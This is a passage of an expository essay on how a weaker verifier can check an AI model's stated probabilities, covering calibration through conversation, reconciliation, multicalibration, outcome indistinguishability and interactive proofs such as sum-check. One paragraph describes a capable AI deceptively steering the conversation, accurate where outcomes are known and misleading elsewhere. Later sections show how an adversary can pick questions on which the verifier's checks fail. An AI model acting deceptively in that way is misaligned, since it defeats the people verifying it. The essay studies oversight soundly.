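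The calibrators never see the patient's data, so the model's own evidence has no further direct effect after round 1. Suppose the patients come from a stable population and the doctor is already calibrated, as in the table. The calibrator for "0.9" will settle on about 0.9, because 90% of the patients given that figure have the disease. The model's estimate in round 3 then matches the doctor's. This shared estimate is better than the model's first one, but only because the doctor combined that first estimate with the examination. The reduction calibrates the model to the doctor's statements but leaves most of the work of combining evidence to the doctor.

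The proof also needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days, which is a billion for ε = δ = 0.1, before counting the constants. That many days is enough for the worst case, in which an opponent picks the outcomes, and ordinary patients might require far fewer.

### Several outcomes, and agreement on actions

If there are d outcomes to estimate, the total squared error can start as high as d, and the bound becomes d/(ε²δ) rounds, which is 10,000 for ten possible diagnoses at the same settings. Each party has to be calibrated on each outcome separately, so the agreement covers marginal probabilities. To agree on combinations of answers, the parties would have to list every combination as a separate outcome, and 20 yes/no questions have more than a million combinations.

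Doctors may not want to state ten probabilities in every round. In another version, each party only recommends an action, such as a treatment or a test. They agree when each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best available. Here ε is measured in utility, the value of the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Each party's forecasts must be right on average for every pair of its own recommendation and the other party's last one. With four treatments, there are 16 pairs.

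This takes about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 at ε = δ = 0.1, however many outcomes there are. Suppose the doctor rejects the model's recommendation because the doctor's forecast makes another treatment better by more than ε. The forecasts are right on average on such days, and expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so switching treatments gains more than ε on average. Progress is slower when the doctor and the model compare probabilities instead, because closing a gap of ε between two probabilities lowers squared error by only ε².

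But agreement on actions is a weaker result than agreement on probabilities. If treatment is the better choice whenever the probability of disease is above 0.5, a doctor at 0.55 and a model at 0.95 will both recommend it and stop talking, even though their probabilities are still far apart.

### What a weaker verifier gains

These theorems, unlike those about ideal Bayesians, apply when the model's advantage is computation. The model's evidence can be anything, including the result of a calculation the verifier could not do, and the outcome can be a mathematical fact. Suppose the questions are about far-off digits of π, and someone computes each digit after the conversation. A verifier that starts by giving each possible digit probability 0.1 will find that when the model gives a claim probability 0.99, the claim is true 99 times in 100. The verifier can then assign 0.99 too, without knowing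 how to compute digits of π.

This is better than copying, because if the model exaggerated and said 1 where 0.9 was right, a conversation-calibrated verifier would learn to say 0.9. But the verifier would have checked the model's record and none of its reasoning, and it could not tell which claims at 0.9 were certain and which were doubtful unless its own evidence helped. Its agreement with the model also applies to a particular sequence of questions, except for a fraction δ that the theorem does not identify in advance.

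The person has to meet the condition too. If a doctor says 0.9 for every patient when 60% have the disease, the model's calibrators will settle near 0.6, the doctor will repeat 0.9, and the two will never agree. The doctor could use the reduction as well, but then a program would be revising the doctor's estimates. Collina and colleagues reasonably argue that people are more likely to satisfy a weak condition than full Bayesian rationality, but they don't test whether real doctors satisfy this one.

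Both parties must also be honest. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, warns in its discussion that a capable AI might deceptively steer the conversation towards its own aims. Seeing outcomes regularly limits the damage, because the verifier's calibrators would soon detect a consistent bias. But this would not protect the verifier from a model that was accurate on the questions with known outcomes and misleading on the others.

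### When the truth never arrives

Every update in the protocol depends on finding out the truth. Two Bayesians with a common and correct prior can use that prior instead. They can imagine an endless series of days drawn from it, and they would agree quickly on most of those days. Today has the same distribution as each imagined day, so they will probably agree within 3/(ε²δ) messages today too. A person and a language model have no such prior, so they still need to find out the truth.

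Collina and colleagues also give a version of their follow-up protocol in which the parties train on a sample of cases with known outcomes, then discuss new cases without being told the answers. The guarantee still holds if the new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. A verifier would lose the guarantee by training on questions people can settle and then moving on to questions nobody can settle.

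Without any outcome data, the verifier can still check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, works out how much this check can show about calibration. He cites an audit of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities, in which the probabilities of three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average. The true frequencies of the three labels can't add up to more than 1, so the average error across the three must be at least 0.14/3, or about 0.05.

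The check can't show which of the three probabilities is wrong or that a model is calibrated. A model that gave 0.9 to claims that were true one time in ten, and 0.1 to their negations, would be perfectly consistent. Kato therefore reads a result of zero as "not refuted". The tightest version of the test is fragile. In one of his examples, a tiny change in the answers moves the guaranteed error from 0 to more than 0.25, and rounding to two decimals moves it back to 0. He designed a steadier version and applied it to four predictors on two public data sets. It proved some miscalibration in all seven combinations that reached the final test, with guaranteed errors from 0.029 to 0.194. A verifier without outcomes can therefore use the check to reject some of a model's probabilities, but passing the check is not a reason to adopt the rest.

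### Whether agreement combines what both parties know

In the earlier example of the two random bits, both parties are conversation-calibrated and immediately agree on 0.5 without using their evidence. The first protocol does not prevent this. *Collaborative Prediction* acknowledges this limitation and then proposes a stronger condition.

The stronger condition, called no conversation swap regret, compares each party's predictions with those of a set of simple rules, such as linear formulas, that use the party's own evidence. For example, on the days when the doctor said 0.4 and the model then said 0.7, none of the model's rules may have a lower squared error than 0.7 does. Conversation calibration is the special case in which the only rules are constants.

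A second requirement, the weak learning condition, is that whenever a rule that uses both parties' evidence beats the best constant guess, some rule that uses only one party's evidence also beats it, if only slightly. Linear formulas of limited size meet this requirement, but the rule for the two bits does not, because it is perfect with both bits and neither bit helps alone.

Together, these conditions imply that the estimates the parties agree on combine their evidence. If the parties have settled on 0.7 for some group of days and a rule using both parties' evidence would do better there, then one party must have a rule using only its own evidence that also beats 0.7 on those days. That contradicts the first condition. Over a long run, the final estimates are therefore about as accurate as the best linear formula applied to the pooled evidence, even though neither party sees the other's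 evidence.

This holds for two Bayesians whatever their prior, whereas the earlier theorem of Frongillo and colleagues requires a prior under which the two parties' pieces of evidence are substitutes. But progress can be slow. The bound on the excess error shrinks with the sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds. And because the comparison is with linear formulas, the guarantee is of little use for derivations whose steps matter only in combination.

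The exchange has to go back and forth, even for linear formulas. Suppose Bob reads a faulty thermometer, and Alice knows only how far off it is each day. Her own best estimate of the temperature is the same every day, so combining her first estimate with Bob's gains nothing. But if Bob speaks first, Alice can subtract the error from his reading.

The same idea works in larger groups. In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025) study networks of predictors in which each sees one piece of evidence and the predictions of a few others. If a path through the network is long enough and includes every piece of evidence many times, the predictor at its end is nearly as good as the best linear predictor. This can fail in shallow networks. On some problems, no predictor in a network of depth 9 gets its squared error below 0.1. *Optimal Networks for Agentic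 Information Aggregation* (2026) shows that a designer who chooses the network can combine d pieces of evidence exactly with at most 4d² predictors.

### Numbers, actions and full explanations

Exchanging recommendations instead of probabilities can prevent evidence from being combined. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give an example with three fair coins, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each worth +1 or −1. The probability that the answer is yes is

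0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

Alice sees the first and third coins, and Bob sees the second. Suppose they are +1, −1 and +1.

| Speaker | If they exchange probabilities | If they exchange answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | Yes |
| Bob | 0.55 | Yes |
| Alice | 0.45 | Yes |

If Bob states his probability of 0.55, Alice can work out what his coin showed and reach the right figure. If they exchange only answers, she learns nothing from him, because he would have said "yes" whatever his coin showed. Their final answer then differs from the best one in a quarter of all cases, and more conversation would never correct it. The error matters little here, since the "yes" they pick in those cases has a probability of 0.45. Economists call a similar failure herding. *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (2026) describes how people act in sequence after seeing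 what others did, a few early movers fix the outcome, and later evidence goes unused.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether language models benefit from exchanging probabilities. Two copies of a model each saw half the map of a small maze and took turns advising on the next move. Stating probabilities instead of naming a move helped GPT-4.1-mini only slightly and the other three models not at all. The researchers then trained a calibrator on 100 mazes with known solutions to correct each stated probability using the one before it. On 30 new mazes, the calibrator at least doubled the success rate after four rounds for all four models.

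The calibrator needs the partner's last number because a model may shift its own stated number towards it. Suppose a model's stated number moves only half as far from 0.5 as its real estimate, and is also pulled by half the distance between 0.5 and its partner's last number. If its real estimate is 0.9 and its partner said 0.3, it states 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6. If its real estimate is 0.7 and its partner said 0.5, it also states 0.6. The calibrator can tell the two cases apart if it knows what the partner said. In tests on small networks trained for the mazes, with both distortions added deliberately, a calibrator that saw both numbers recovered nearly all the lost performance.

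The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, which explains part of the language models' gain. For GPT-5.4-nano, a simple rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the calibrator. For GPT-5, the calibrator did slightly better than that rule, so it was probably correcting more than a preference for rare moves. Both models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may state and use probabilities better.

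Sending the full response, including the reasoning, worked worst. The two models tested this way, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, had success rates close to zero. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map, so it seems to have had trouble using its partner's explanation. A corrected number was easier to use, but the correction depended on 100 mazes whose solutions the researchers knew.

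## Agreement over a chosen population of questions

The calibrator in the maze experiment could correct new probabilities because the new mazes were of the same kind as those it had learned from. But a question belongs to many kinds at once, and the answer may be "yes" with a different frequency in each. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949, in a passage Höltgen quotes, that "an individual thing or event may be incorporated in many reference classes". A reference class is a group of cases in which the frequency of an outcome is used as its probability for any one member. Someone has to choose which class to use, and philosophers call this the reference class problem.

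Suppose a model claims that a certain inequality holds. Past claims about inequalities were true 60% of the time, claims that the model backed with a long derivation were true 80% of the time, and claims that the verifier found confusing were true 40% of the time. This claim belongs to all three classes. There may be very few past claims that share all three features, and each further feature leaves fewer, until a class defined by everything known about the claim contains only the claim itself.

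Höltgen argues that this is not really a problem. If every probability comes from a method of prediction, we can pick a method that is calibrated on the sets of cases we care about. He adds that choosing a reference class doesn't determine the probability, since two mortality tables can give different figures for the same kind of person. This is good advice for one forecaster choosing a method. But a verifier and a model that use different methods can both be calibrated on every set we care about and still give 0.3 and 0.7 for the same question, so we also need a way to decide which one should change its probability.

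### Correcting whichever predictor is wrong

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that two parties who accept the same data cannot keep very different probabilities for many cases unless one refuses a correction that the data support. Unlike Aumann's two reasoners, who had the same prior but different evidence, these parties share the evidence, a set of cases with known outcomes, and may have built their predictors by entirely different methods.

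The procedure, called Reconcile, needs a tolerance ε and a fraction α:

1. Find the questions on which the two predictors differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a fraction α of all questions, stop.
2. Split them into the questions where the first predictor is higher and those where it is lower.
3. In each part, compare each predictor's average with the fraction of answers that were "yes".
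4. Take the predictor and the part for which (share of all questions) × (error of the average)² is largest, and shift that predictor's probabilities in that part by the error.
5. Go back to step 1.

Suppose a verifier's and a model's probabilities of "yes" differ by more than 0.1 on 200 of 1,000 questions. On those 200, the verifier's probabilities average 0.3 and the model's average 0.7, and the answer is "yes" for 65%. The verifier's average is off by 0.35 and the model's by 0.05, so the procedure adds 0.35 to each of the verifier's 200 probabilities. This lowers the verifier's mean squared error over all 1,000 questions by 0.2 × 0.35² = 0.0245.

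Shifting a group of estimates so that they are right on average lowers the group's squared error by the square of the shift, as with the doctor's corrections to the model. The factor is 0.2 because the 200 questions are a fifth of the total.

One shift may not be enough, because it moves all 200 probabilities by the same amount. Suppose the verifier gave "yes" a probability of 0.1 on 100 of the questions and 0.5 on the other 100, while the model gave it 0.7 on all of them. The answer is "yes" for 60 of the first 100 and 70 of the second. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the procedure makes three corrections.

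| Step | Verifier, first 100 | Verifier, second 100 | Model, all 200 | Fall in verifier's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | |
| Raise all 200 by 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.0245 |
| Raise the first 100 by 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.00225 |
| Lower the second 100 by 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00225 |

The verifier ends up more accurate than the model on the first hundred questions. Its probabilities already reflected a difference between the two halves that the model's did not, and the corrections preserved that difference, whereas copying the model would have erased it.

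But the verifier cannot use its new probabilities without the model. It has learned how far to shift its original probability when the model's differs, so it has to compare the two on each new question.

### Why the corrections must end

If the predictors differ by more than ε on at least a fraction α of the questions, one of the two parts contains at least α/2 of all questions. The predictors' averages in that part are more than ε apart, so the true frequency is at least ε/2 away from one of them. Correcting that predictor lowers its squared error by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

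Squared error cannot fall below 0, so the corrections must end, and they can end only when the predictors nearly agree. Roth and colleagues round each shift to a grid, which at worst halves the reduction in error. The number of corrections is therefore at most 16/(αε²) times the sum of the two starting errors. If those errors are 0.24 and 0.15, as in the opening example of 1,000 questions, the limit at ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05 is 12,480. Three corrections were enough in the table above, which suggests that the bound can be very loose.

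The parties also need enough fresh outcomes, which neither predictor was trained on, to measure the frequencies. The number of cases needed grows like 1/(α³ε²). Roth and colleagues call this remarkably small, because estimating the frequency in one class of size α already takes about 1/(αε²) cases. But the constants are large. At the same settings, their theorem guarantees disagreement on at most 10% of the population, with 95% confidence, only with more than 200 million cases. This is a worst-case figure, and ordinary predictors may need far fewer.

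The number of outcomes a verifier needs to reconcile with a model does not depend on how large or complicated either of them is, and the verifier does not have to understand the model.

The verifier may not need probabilities of its own. Roth and colleagues also describe a "contestable" model, which comes with a fixed set of cases with known outcomes. Anyone can challenge the model by naming a group of cases. If the group is large enough and the model's average prediction for it is clearly wrong, a program corrects the model. Otherwise, the program rejects the challenge. The number of challenges that one set of cases can handle grows exponentially with the size of the set. A person who suspects that a model is overconfident about, say, claims that rest on a single source could test this by naming those claims as the group.

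### Agreement without truth

As *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) summarises the idea, nobody can know the probability of a single case, but data can refute a model of such probabilities. A model that survives this test may still be false. Roth and colleagues imagine a world where the chance of rain is 1/2 every day, and another where God chose half of the days at random before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Someone who knows only the dates and the weather so far cannot tell the two worlds apart. Two forecasters who both say 0.5 agree in either world, so the procedure has nothing to correct.

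The procedure can stop while better probabilities are still attainable. Suppose 1,000 claims each come with a derivation. The model can check whether the algebra is sound, and the verifier can check whether the cited theorem exists.

| Claims | Algebra | Cited theorem | Model | Verifier | Both, after reconciling | Fraction true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | sound | exists | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
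| 250 | sound | invented | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 250 | flawed | exists | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 250 | flawed | invented | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Both parties start out perfectly calibrated. Of the 500 claims to which the model gives 0.8, for example, 400 are true. The procedure changes only the two middle rows, where the parties differ, and moves both to 0.6, which is right. They now agree on every claim and each has a lower squared error, but they are still wrong by 0.2 on the half of the claims in the first and last rows. They are also no longer calibrated, since every claim to which they now give 0.8 is true.

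Roth and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this by correcting the predictors separately for every pair of numbers they give, much as conversation calibration does. All the claims to which both parties gave 0.8 are true, so both move to 1.0, and in the last row both move to 0.2. The number of cases this variant needs grows like 1/(αε⁴), which is less than 1/(α³ε²) when α is smaller than ε and more when α is well above ε. It still cannot find a distinction that neither party's numbers reflect.

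The agreement also leaves out a small fraction of cases. Roth and colleagues imagine an objection from "Kasey", who is among the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree, and for whom their agreement about everyone else is little comfort. They reply that because such people are few, an institution can have a panel of experts consider each one, or can use whichever prediction favours that person. A verifier could similarly treat the remaining disagreements as a short list of questions to check more thoroughly.

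Close probabilities also don't guarantee the same decision. If the verifier ends at 0.60 and the model at 0.70, they agree to within 0.1, but a doctor who treats when the probability is above 0.65 would treat the patient based on the model's probability but not the verifier's. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) extends the procedure so that the two predictors also lead to the same action for nearly everyone.

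### Calibration within many groups

In the table of derivations, each party was calibrated over all the claims but not within the groups that the other could recognise. For example, when the algebra was sound, every claim that the verifier gave a probability of 0.8 was true.

Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. In every group S, a fraction v of the questions that receive probability v must have the answer "yes", for every value v and apart from a small allowed error. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to protect minorities from predictors that are accurate only on average. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease predictor that is calibrated for the whole population but not for patients with a rare medical history, who barely affect the overall figures. Nobody should trust this predictor to make decisions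 for those patients.

For a verifier, the useful groups are those that the model can recognise. If the collection includes "claims whose algebra the model finds sound", the verifier must take the algebra into account to satisfy the condition, even if it cannot follow the algebra. It needs to be given which claims are in the group and how many turned out true.

The collection can be large, but it can never include every possible group. Some groups contain only one question, and a predictor calibrated on those would have to give each question's individual probability. For any collection small enough to check against data, two multicalibrated predictors may disagree on many questions. The questions on which they disagree then form a group missing from the collection. The reconciliation procedure finds such groups and adds them.

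### Outcomes that no test can tell apart

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) starts from a different idea, borrowed from cryptography. It replaces the real outcome of every case with the toss of a coin weighted by the predicted probability, so a prediction of 0.7 gives "yes" seven times in ten on average. The predictor is good if a given set of tests cannot distinguish these simulated outcomes from the real ones.

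Formally, a test is a program that receives a case and an outcome and returns 1 or 0. A predictor is outcome-indistinguishable for a class of tests if, for every test in the class,

|Pr[test returns 1 on real outcomes] − Pr[test returns 1 on made-up outcomes]| ≤ ε.

The verifier in the earlier example gives 0.6 to all 1,000 questions, when the answer is "yes" for 90% of the first 500 and 30% of the rest. One possible test returns 1 if the question is among the first 500 and the outcome is "yes". With real outcomes, the test returns 1 for 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of questions, and with made-up ones for 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The verifier therefore fails for any ε below 0.15.

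Dwork and colleagues define four levels, which differ in how much access the test has to the predictor. They illustrate the levels with a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving for five years.

| Level | What the board sees besides patients' files and outcomes |
|---|---|
| No access | Nothing |
| Sample access | The program's prediction for each patient in the sample |
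| Oracle access | Its predictions for any patients, real or invented, that the board asks about |
| Code access | The full program |

A predictor meets the first level if its average is right in each of a collection of groups. If the only group is "all questions", a predictor could pass by giving 0.3 to the first 500 questions and 0.9 to the rest, which swaps the correct values, because its average is still 0.6. At the second level, a test that sees the predictions can detect the error, since only 30% of the questions given 0.9 have the answer "yes". Dwork and colleagues prove that the second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, with one or two groups for each test.

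A method like the earlier one builds predictors for all four levels. It looks for a test that succeeds, uses it to correct the predictor, and repeats until no test succeeds. At the first two levels, the finished predictor is only about 1/ε² times as large as one of the tests, however complicated the real world is. At the third, each correction may build in several copies of the previous predictor, one for each question the test asks. If each test asks q questions, the size grows by a factor of q raised to a multiple of 1/ε². For ten questions and ε = 0.1, that factor is 10 raised to a multiple of 100.

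Dwork and colleagues also show that part of this computation is probably unavoidable, because a weak test that can make queries is surprisingly powerful. Their argument uses cliques, which are sets of people in a network who all know each other. Counting cliques of four is believed to be harder than counting cliques of three, and the difficulty is believed to keep growing with the size of the clique. But anyone who can get answers to the easier problem has a shortcut. They can count the cliques of five by getting the number of cliques of four among each person's acquaintances, adding up the results and dividing by five, since each clique of five is counted once for each member.

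A test that could never count large cliques itself can therefore check a predictor's answers about them by asking the predictor about slightly smaller ones. Other tests check those answers against cliques that are smaller still, down to a size that a test can count directly. To pass the whole chain, the predictor must really be able to do the hard calculation. (The full construction turns the counts into yes/no questions and includes a way to correct occasional wrong answers.)

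Dwork and colleagues conclude that when courts use risk scores, auditors should be able to put their own cases to the program, because a list of its past predictions allows only weaker tests. Similarly, a verifier that can only read the model's record is limited to the second level, while one that can ask follow-up questions may be able to check calculations it could not do itself. However, the tests in this construction also use true answers at every level of difficulty, which a real verifier may not have.

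### Agreement depends on the tests

Two predictors can pass the same tests and still assign very different probabilities. In the earlier example of the pseudorandom generator, a verifier without the seed gives 0.5 for every next bit. No feasible test without the seed can distinguish the verifier's sampled bits from the real ones, so the verifier passes. A model with the seed gives 0 or 1, and it also passes because its sampled bits are identical to the real ones. The verifier's and model's probabilities differ by 0.5 on every bit.

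A further test could check whether the outcome matches the model's prediction. Real bits always match, while the verifier's made-up bits match half the time, so the verifier fails this test by 0.5. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, note that the best of all possible tests separates a predictor from the truth by exactly the average gap between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. Passing a limited class of tests does not guarantee that this gap is small.

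Dwork and colleagues accept this consequence. They describe their result as showing that one can learn an incorrect model of the world whose errors no efficient inspection can detect. Once a verifier passes all the tests it can run, those tests can't improve it further, but a stronger model can help by supplying new ones.

Some tests of a forecaster work only when there is a second forecaster to compare it with. As Roth and colleagues recount, the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass any test of its record that a forecaster with the true probabilities would be sure to pass. But later researchers found tests that compare two forecasters and can identify the ignorant one if the other knows the true probabilities. If one repeatedly says 0.3 when the other says 0.7, they can't both be right, and the outcomes will show which is wrong. A verifier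 judging a model by its track record is therefore better off comparing it with a second, independent model.

### When the questions change

All of these guarantees are averages over the population from which the data came. Suppose a verifier and a model agree exactly on 99% of questions and differ by 0.8 on the remaining 1%. Their average gap is 0.008, but it rises to 0.8 if someone asks only questions from that 1%.

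Hu and colleagues describe how this could matter for a self-driving car. An image classifier that looks for obstructions on the road might be wrong 1% of the time. Most obstructions are harmless, such as leaves, and parked vehicles may appear in fewer than 1% of images. All of the errors could be on the parked vehicles.

We can limit the damage if we know how much the population has changed. Let g(x) be the gap between the two parties on question x, let Q(x) be the probability of drawing x from the old population, and let R(x) be the probability of drawing it from the new one. Suppose no question has become more than W times as likely, so that R(x) ≤ W·Q(x) for every x. Since a gap is never negative,

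Σ R(x)·g(x) ≤ W · Σ Q(x)·g(x).

The average gap therefore grows at most W-fold. In the example, each question in the 1% becomes 100 times as likely, and 100 × 0.008 = 0.8, so the gap reaches the bound exactly. If the new population includes questions that could never have come up in the old one, no finite W works, so there is no guarantee.

After reconciliation, a somewhat better bound holds. The two predictors differ by more than ε on less than a fraction α of the old population, so they differ by that much on less than a fraction Wα of the new one. On every other question the gap is at most ε, so the average gap over the new population is at most Wα + ε. Roth and colleagues prove the case in which the new population is one group from the old. If the group makes up a tenth of the old population, W is 10, and predictors that agreed within 0.01 on 99% of cases have an average gap of at most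 0.11 in the group. If it makes up a hundredth, the bound is 1.01, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

Calibration has no such protection. The verifier's flat 0.6 is calibrated only on an even mix of the two groups of 500 questions. If people ask only the first group, no question becomes more than twice as likely, yet the calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.3, because the errors on the second group no longer cancel those on the first. A perfectly multicalibrated predictor is calibrated within each group separately, so it stays calibrated if the new population changes only the mix of groups and not the relative likelihood of questions within each group.

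### Who should choose the questions

The best population is the set of questions people will use the probabilities for, so the people who rely on the probabilities have the strongest claim to choose it. A model's developer would have a reason to prefer questions the model does well on. The people relying on the probabilities may also want to give some questions more weight than their frequency suggests. Hu and colleagues argue that a predictor with an average error of 0.2 can be preferable to one with 0.1 if it does much better on the tests that matter most, such as those for large obstructions.

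Once the population is fixed, the questions for checking should be a random sample from it, and the model should give its probabilities before it can know the outcomes. Höltgen calculates how often a random sample would mislead. If a predictor's probabilities are 0.2 too high on average over the whole population, the average error would appear to be below 0.05 in at most about one in ten samples of 200 cases, and in at most about one in 250 samples of 500 cases. These figures apply only if the sample is unbiased, because a party that could discard inconvenient cases could make the error look as small as it liked.

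A random sample also does not protect against someone who chooses the questions later. An adversary who can see both parties' probabilities can find the 1% of questions on which they differ by 0.8 without understanding the subject. Trying questions at random finds one about every hundred attempts, and the adversary can then ask only those. This makes the average gap 0.8 if the adversary controls all the questions. If the adversary controls only 5% and the rest come from the original population, the average gap is at most 0.95 × 0.008 + 0.05 × 0.8, or just under 0.05.

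The conversation protocol of Collina and colleagues works even when an opponent chooses every case, because both parties keep adjusting to the outcomes. It relies on a 1998 result by the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra, who showed that a forecaster can stay calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the forecaster's algorithm. But the forecaster has to learn the true answer after each question. Höltgen also points out that such methods often settle on giving the overall frequency for every question, so their probabilities can be calibrated but nearly useless for decisions.

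If the questions are adversarial and the verifier never learns the outcomes, good average results on any earlier population of questions give it no reason to trust the model's probability for the current question. The verifier would need evidence about that particular question that it could check without learning the answer.

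## Proving a stated probability to a weaker checker

Such evidence can exist if the two parties have agreed exactly which distribution the probability refers to. For three fair coin tosses, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the statement "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃" is true in five of the eight possible results, so its probability is 5/8. For 100 tosses, there are about 10³⁰ possible results, too many for any computer to go through. A verifier can still check a claimed count of the results that make a statement true, and therefore its probability, by asking the stronger model one short question per toss and doing one small calculation at the end.

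In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power tosses coins and questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) showed in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that such proofs can establish exact counts, which surprised most theorists. For example, a prover can show that a network can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match by presenting such a colouring. Nobody knows a short written proof that works in general for networks with no such colouring, but an interactive proof can establish that the number of valid colourings is zero.

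### The sum-check protocol

Lund and colleagues credit László Babai and Lance Fortnow, and separately Adi Shamir, with the version for logical formulas that follows. It first turns the statement into arithmetic. "A and B" becomes A × B, and "A or B" becomes A + B − AB, which gives

f = x₁x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃.

This equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, so the count is the sum of f over all eight results. Unlike the original statement, f also has a value when x₁ is a number like 7. Such inputs don't correspond to coin tosses, but they let the verifier catch errors. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers that differ by a multiple of 101 count as equal. Since 101 is larger than 8, the possible counts stay distinct.

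1. The prover claims that the count is 5.
2. The prover leaves x₁ open, writing X for it, and adds up f over the four results for the other two tosses. This gives X + 2, which it sends to the verifier. The values at X = 0 and X = 1 are 2 and 3, and the verifier checks that they add up to 5.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7. The prover's formula gives 7 + 2 = 9, so the prover must now defend the claim that the remaining sum is 9 when x₁ = 7.
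4. The prover leaves x₂ open and sends 7X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 8, which add up to 9. The verifier picks 3, and the formula gives 22.
5. The prover leaves x₃ open and sends 21 − 20X. The values are 21 and 1, which add up to 22. The verifier picks 5, and the formula gives −79.
6. The verifier works out f(7, 3, 5) = 21 + 5 − 105 = −79 for itself. The numbers match, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the count is 6. It can't send X + 2, because the values would not add up to 6, so it has to send a false formula. The table shows one attempt.

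| Round | Correct formula | False formula | False values at 0 and 1 | Challenge | Correct result | False result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X + 2 | 2X + 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| 2 | 7X + 1 | 14X + 1 | 1 + 15 = 16 | 3 | 22 | 43 |
| 3 | 21 − 20X | X + 21 | 21 + 22 = 43 | 5 | −79 | 26 |

Each false formula passes the addition check but leaves the prover with another false claim to prove. At the end, the verifier calculates −79, which equals 22 modulo 101, not 26, so it rejects.

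The prover could have escaped detection only if a challenge had landed where the false and correct formulas agree. Both formulas are straight lines, and two different lines meet in at most one point, so at most one of the 101 possible challenges in each round helps the prover. Over three rounds, a false claim therefore goes undetected with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%. The prover must send each formula before it sees the challenge, because otherwise it could choose a false formula that gives the right value there.

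The 3% is the chance that a false claim passes. The share of accepted claims that are false also depends on how many claims were false to begin with. If a verifier thought beforehand that 99% of such claims were false, and every false claim passed with probability 3/101, it should expect only about 25% of the accepted claims to be true. Requiring a second run with fresh challenges would raise this to 92%. Using a larger prime helps more. For 100 tosses, the prime must be above 2¹⁰⁰ anyway to keep the possible counts distinct. If no toss appears more than ten times in the statement, the chance that a false claim passes is then below 10⁻²⁷.

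### Conditional probabilities and other distributions

Proving a conditional probability takes two counts. For example, to find the probability that the third toss was heads given that the statement is true, the prover counts the results that make the statement true, which is five, and those among them where the third toss is heads, which is four. The prover proves both counts, and the verifier divides to get 4/5. If the prover's ratio is wrong, at least one of its counts must be wrong. Here the proof establishes a Bayesian update from a prior of 0.5 for heads to a posterior of 0.8.

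The tosses need not be fair. Replacing x₃ with "a or b", where a and b are two fair tosses, gives an event that happens three times in four. The full statement is then true for 13 of the 16 possible results. In general, if a program tosses fair coins and then outputs yes or no, its probability of outputting yes is the fraction of coin sequences that produce a yes. The theorem of Lund and colleagues covers these counts for any program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.

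Their own protocol counts the ways to pair N boys with N girls so that every pair is on a list of permitted pairs. Dividing by the number of all possible pairings gives the probability that a random pairing is permitted. The count is the permanent of a matrix, and the prover can answer the verifier's questions just by computing more permanents. A program meant to compute permanents can therefore act as its own prover. The verifier questions it and concludes, with high confidence, either that the program's answer is right or that the program makes a mistake somewhere.

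The clique-counting tests of Dwork and colleagues also used a predictor's answers to smaller problems, but they needed true outcomes at every level of difficulty. In sum-check, the verifier needs only the value of f at one point, which it can calculate.

The practical obstacle is how much the honest prover must compute. It has to add up f over every combination of the remaining tosses, which no real computer, including one running a language model, can do for 100 tosses unless the statement has some structure to exploit. Newer protocols limit the prover's work as well as the verifier's. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does this for calculations that consult an outside source, such as a person's judgement, using one prover where debate uses two. The prover first sends checksums of the source's answers, so that it can't easily change the answers later. *Interactive Proofs as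 a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) uses the prover's role to test language models. An AI agent receives a problem and the required message format, then has to convince a verifier program running on a local server.

### Paying for the true probability

Sum-check takes one round of questions per toss. Lund and colleagues point out that if a fixed number of rounds were enough for their counting problem, a widely held belief in complexity theory would be false. Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, obtain the same number in a single message by paying for it. They call the prover Merlin and the verifier Arthur. With the three coins, the procedure is:

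1. Merlin states a probability q.
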